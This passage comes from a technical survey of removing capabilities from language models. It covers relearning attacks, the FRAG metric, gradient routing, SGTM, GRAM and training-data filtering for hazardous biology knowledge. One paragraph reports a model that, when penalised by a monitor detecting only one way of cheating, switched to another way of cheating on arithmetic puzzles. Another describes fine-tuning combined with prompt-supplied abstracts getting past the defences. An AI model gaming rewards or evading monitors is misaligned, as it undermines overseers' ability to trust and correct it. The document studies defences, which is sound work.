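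This resistance is impressive, and JensUn reduces retained ability only modestly. But the score was still rising slowly at 1,000 steps, and without a model that never knew the events for comparison, we can't tell how many answers such training would teach from scratch. JensUn might also have taught the model a separate refusal for each event while leaving the facts in the network, in which case retraining on Salem would not recover the facts about Krakatoa.

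### Which weights move, and how far

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed weight-divergence regularization in 2025, hoping that moving the weights far from their original values would slow relearning. It did far more damage than RMU in Wybitul and colleagues' experiments.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) argues that how far a model's weights move is a poor guide to its robustness. Adding random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5 14B moved the model 404 units from its starting point. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and training on the retain set then lowered it slightly further. The model had forgotten very little, but it would look robust if judged only by distance or only by recovery.

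They propose a score called the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG), which depends on which weights changed. For a weight W whose input has average strength x_F on the forget set and x_R on the retain set, they define

forget importance = |W| × x_F / x_R

retain importance = |W| × x_R / x_F

FRAG = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)

where each cosine compares two lists that cover all the weights. For example, take two weights of size 1. The first has x_F = 4 and x_R = 1, and the second has the reverse. Changing only the first gives a score of 0.94, while changing both equally gives 0.

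The score can predict relearning because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the strength of its input. If that input is inactive on the attacker's data, retraining cannot alter the weight, so the change remains. The argument is weaker when the attacker has some of the forget set, since that data activates the input.

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 unlearned models with an attacker who had both the forget and retain sets. Higher scores should mean less relearning, so a good predictor should have a negative correlation with the amount relearned. FRAG's rank correlation was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models from Chen and colleagues' own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. However, most fine-tuning methods had scores close to zero, so FRAG is much better at telling pruned models from fine-tuned ones than at ranking fine-tuned models.

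The pruning method FRP zeroes weights that are important for the forget set but not for the retain set. It reduced Qwen's cybersecurity accuracy to 42.9%, and training on the retain set didn't raise it. But FRP also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, a loss few developers would accept. In a smaller model, FRP allowed two to five times less relearning than versions of RMU with similar retained ability.

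### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A relearning test is informative only if the attack works. Chen and colleagues started with one RMU model, a Llama 3.2 1B whose forget set covered some of the invented authors in TOFU. They retrained it in several ways, each time for a single pass over the forget and retain sets. Extraction strength runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model can complete an answer after seeing little of it. Before retraining, the model scored 0.035 on extraction strength and 0.581 on retained ability.

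| Optimizer | Learning rate | Extraction strength | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.587 |
| AdamW | 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.592 |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.445 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| Adafactor | 0.0001 | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| Adagrad | 0.0001 | 0.597 | 0.590 |

Relearning depends on both the data and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD changed the model too little to recover anything, while Adafactor damaged it too much. Adagrad at the same learning rate recovered most of the forgotten material, so a researcher who tried only SGD and Adafactor would wrongly conclude that RMU is robust. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, retraining on the forget set or the retain set alone left extraction strength at about 0.04.

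Every method in this comparison failed under longer attacks. After ten passes with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. A model that had not previously been trained on the forget set reached only 0.365, although it started at almost the same level as the FRP model. FRP therefore slows relearning, but the model still relearns the forget set much faster than a model learning it for the first time.

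Of the methods described here, only distillation has matched a model that never had the knowledge, and only in small networks with targets that are easy to label. CIR and JensUn avoid much of the fast relearning without replacing the network, but neither has been compared with a model that never had the knowledge. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a developer who wants to remove virology knowledge from a large model, rather than just slow its relearning, will have to rebuild most of the network.

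## Training a model so that a capability can later be removed

A developer would not have to rebuild a network if its original training had prepared it for the removal. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed reserving part of a network for an unwanted capability, training the network so that the capability develops there, and then deleting that part. The developer then doesn't need to search for the capability or rely on the network happening to store it separately.

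### Controlling which weights learn from which text

Normally, every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the change to a weight w is

change in w = −η × m × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on the example, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 if the weight may learn from this example and 0 if it may not.

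Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When they labeled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the ability than leaving the labeled stories out of training did. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it became.

They then trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. The fourth premise failed because the rest of the network had come to depend on the reserved units for general text as well. Brief fine-tuning on general text repaired most of this damage. After further training on two virology papers, the loss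 was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version that trains the network to work without its reserved part. Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM to vary entanglement. In each layer, they reserved the same small set of attention heads and MLP units as Shilov and colleagues did in their main experiment. They left all other weights unreserved, including those that represent the input words.

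The method uses a classifier to sort training text into a forget group and a retain group, and leaves text unlabeled when the classifier isn't confident about it.

| Kind of example | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Do reserved weights learn? | Do ordinary weights learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | On | Yes | No |
| Retain | Set to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | On | Yes | Yes |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The retain examples have already trained the ordinary weights to manage without them.

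A toy network with three weights shows what each kind of training example does. The ordinary part has one weight for a biology fact and one for a history fact, and the reserved part has a second weight for the biology fact. The model's score for a fact is the sum of the active weights for that fact, and the target is 1. Each example adds half the remaining error to every weight it is allowed to update.

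| Step | Ordinary weight, biology | Ordinary weight, history | Reserved weight, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forget example: an article stating the biology fact | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Retain example: an article stating the history fact | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unlabeled example: a travel article that mentions the biology fact | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reserved weight set to zero | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

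The unlabeled travel article taught the ordinary part something about biology, but less than it would have under data filtering. Filtering would have removed the first article, so the error on the travel article would have been 1, and training on it would have raised the ordinary weight to 0.5. If ten labeled articles had come first, the reserved weight would have reached 0.999, and the travel article would have added only 0.0005 to the ordinary weight.

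### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They explain that labeled text builds useful features in the reserved part, and that these features also respond to related unlabeled text and reduce the model's errors on it. Little error then remains to train the ordinary weights to do the same thing. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering, since a filter does nothing about the documents it misses.

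The effect can extend well beyond what was labelled. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the running sum between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They switched off all masking and measured how strongly new stories would change each part of the network, relative to the size of its weights. Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights, and English stories mostly changed the ordinary ones. But the ordinary weights received only slightly weaker updates from Spanish than from English. Update size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in the ordinary weights, and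 Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

They also measured how much Spanish got through, using a quantity they call leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach a normal model as much / unlabeled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as a normally trained model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. Under data filtering it would be 100% by definition, because the model would train normally on all the unlabeled text.

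Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. If the trend continued, routing would work with less accurate labels in larger models. But the largest model tested is less than a hundredth of the size of Zephyr, which is itself small by current standards. Spanish is also much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

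### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier assigned to biology. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

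They expressed each model's performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% on a subject means a normally trained model could have done equally well with 38% less computation. The last column shows how much further training on biology text each model needed to match the unfiltered model on biology.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighboring subjects | Penalty on general subjects | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
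|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because they were trained on more general text with the same amount of computation. SGTM had a modest general penalty of about 6%, but it substantially reduced performance on neighboring subjects. A developer who wanted to keep medicine and chemistry might reasonably choose the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology. Shilov and colleagues make the narrower claim that SGTM removed more biology at any given level of performance on the other subjects, and their curves support it.

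The relearning result matters more for the fifth premise. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens to recover it, about a seventh of what the SGTM model needed. The filtered models, which had seen little or no biology, provide a comparison that most work on unlearning lacks. The SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as they did.

Part of this resistance might come from SGTM being a slightly worse model overall. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were equally good at general subjects. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but it recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge was only superficially removed.

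A developer might also want to keep the full model for approved researchers, as Li and colleagues suggested for virology. The standard settings suit this poorly, because so few weights could learn from biology articles that the model's penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion. A looser version reserved more units and let some shared weights learn from every article. Its penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

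These models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, to be meaningful, so all the results are based on how well the models predict text.

### Larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small removable MLP module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch any combination of modules on or off, so one training run replaces several runs on filtered data.

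They report a compute ratio, which is the share of normal training an ordinary model needs to match the tested model's loss. If a model with its virology module removed predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 6,000 of 10,000 steps, its ratio is 0.6. A lower ratio on an unwanted subject means better removal, and a ratio near 1 on a wanted subject means the model's ability there is intact.

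With accurate labels, GRAM closely matched data filtering on both wanted and unwanted subjects in models with 800 million parameters. With labels for only half the training data, GRAM's average ratio on unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This result is further evidence of absorption, from realistic text and a model more than ten times the size of those used to measure leakage.

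Removal also became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general language from any text, while large ones learn more subject-specific material, which a model without the module can't pick up elsewhere. The trend is encouraging but rests on a single run at each of 2 and 5 billion parameters. With its virology module on, the largest model did better on virology than the trend predicted, which Roland and colleagues attribute to how GRAM's training settings interact with model size. The relearning test was also mild, with about half a million tokens per subject.

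Roland and colleagues also tested an alternative to gradient routing, in which they trained a model on the core data alone and then added a separate low-rank adapter for each subject. With accurate labels, this came about as close to filtering's results as GRAM did. It did worse when several adapters were on at once, and it was no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. A developer with good labels may therefore not need gradient routing, only a way to keep the unwanted subject out of the shared weights.

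Routing can also start after pretraining and target a behavior instead of knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that cheat on tasks to earn higher reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using a monitor that could detect only one way of cheating. When they penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the flagged attempts to a removable adapter, deleting the adapter reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. A version for supervised training also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model.

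### Filtering the training data

The simpler alternative is to leave the unwanted text out. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Its pipeline has two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, extracted by a language model from papers on hazardous biology, flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

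The first stage takes little computation, and the whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags. The first two columns of the table measure hazardous biology knowledge. The first excludes questions that models could guess from the answer options, and the second shows accuracy when the model rates each answer separately. Random guessing gives 25% in both.

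| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

General knowledge hardly changed. The multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, perhaps because the models could still exploit hints in the answer options.

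The filtered models also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the best defenses applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. An attacker with enough money could train for longer, but might struggle to find the data. The WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make.

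Filtering works less well when someone supplies the information in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question along with the relevant abstract. The models answered well, as we would expect from the argument about defining a tiger in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

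The blocklist also discards much harmless text. On a test set it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. A larger share of these were probably harmless than on the test set, where more than a third of all documents were targets. In one version, the classifier had a less cautious threshold and removed only 0.94% of the documents, about a ninth of those the blocklist had flagged.

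Filtering smaller pieces of text wastes less data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine and kept the rest of each document. For the same loss of medical ability, this harmed biology ability less than removing whole documents did. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens hurt performance on medical text as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing documents. Both kinds of filtering had stronger effects in larger models. The largest model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, while its biology score fell slightly and its scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

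Rathi and Radford also found that, at the largest model size, a model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to regain normal medical ability as one trained without the medical tokens. So the wanted abilities don't supply everything needed to relearn medicine quickly, even though biology is much closer to medicine than English is to Korean.

Filtering may suit knowledge better than behavior. *Deep Ignorance* cites earlier experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. It suggests that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can arise without any particular document. Ward and colleagues' routing is promising for such tendencies because it acts on the model's own behavior during training.

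### How the training text groups facts

A developer may be able to make later unlearning easier without reserving any weights. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models 862 facts about 100 fictional people and then tried to remove about 100 of the facts. They varied how the training text presented the facts, for example as a flowing biography or as separate sentences.

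Selectivity is the area under a curve that plots knowledge of wanted facts against knowledge of unwanted facts, with both scaled to start at 1. A score of 0.5 means that wanted and unwanted facts disappear at the same rate, and a higher score means that unwanted facts disappear faster. The table shows results for gradient ascent with one newly worded sentence per unwanted fact.

| Model | Biographies, scattered facts removed | Biographies, all facts about some people removed | Separate sentences, scattered facts removed |
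|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Unlearning was hardly selective when a biography mixed wanted and unwanted facts. Removing everything about a person worked better, but this changed which facts the model had to forget. The comparison with separate sentences better isolates the effect of wording, because the facts stayed the same. Entanglement therefore depends partly on how the training text presents facts, not only on how the facts are related.

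Teaching each fact in several wordings also helped. In 44 of 48 comparisons, it made unlearning at least as selective as teaching each fact in one wording. Wu and colleagues' scores compare the loss of unwanted facts with the loss of wanted ones, and both kinds had several wordings, so selectivity could improve even though repetition should make each fact harder to remove.

The improvements are modest, and Wu and colleagues tested only the models' answers, not how quickly the models relearned the facts. Wu and colleagues also taught the facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that some unlearning methods worked much better on facts taught this way than on knowledge from pretraining. Rewriting pretraining data might therefore help less.

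### Choosing what to remove before training

All these methods require the developer to anticipate what someone will want removed. This is a serious problem for privacy, because nobody knows in advance who will ask a company to delete their data. Wu and colleagues note that some celebrities may want a model to forget the family details on their Wikipedia pages, while others don't mind. The methods also can't help with models that already exist.

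The objection is much weaker for dangerous knowledge. Developers have worried about virology and cyberattacks for years, and they can list such subjects before training. They could reserve a removable module for each of many subjects and delete one years later if it turned out to be dangerous. Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 in a small model trained on children's stories. Removal became only slightly less effective, but the model's performance on the other stories was about 12% below normal in terms of compute.

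Absorption helps with examples that the developer fails to label, but not with a danger that nobody thought of. It could also draw in knowledge that the developer wants to keep. "Texas" was absorbed along with "California" although nobody intended it, and a virology module might similarly absorb much of what a model knows about vaccines. SGTM's 38% penalty on neighboring subjects may be partly due to this, though some loss is unavoidable when biology articles also contain medical knowledge.

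Labels must also put the boundary between what to remove and what to keep in the right place, which again depends on the first premise. Roland and colleagues accept that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that separates them cleanly. If the developer puts the boundary in the wrong place, correcting it means training again, and even the modest models in *Deep Ignorance* required a computing contract worth $476,000. Choosing the wrong facts to unlearn after training is much cheaper to correct, as long as the developer has kept a copy of the original model.
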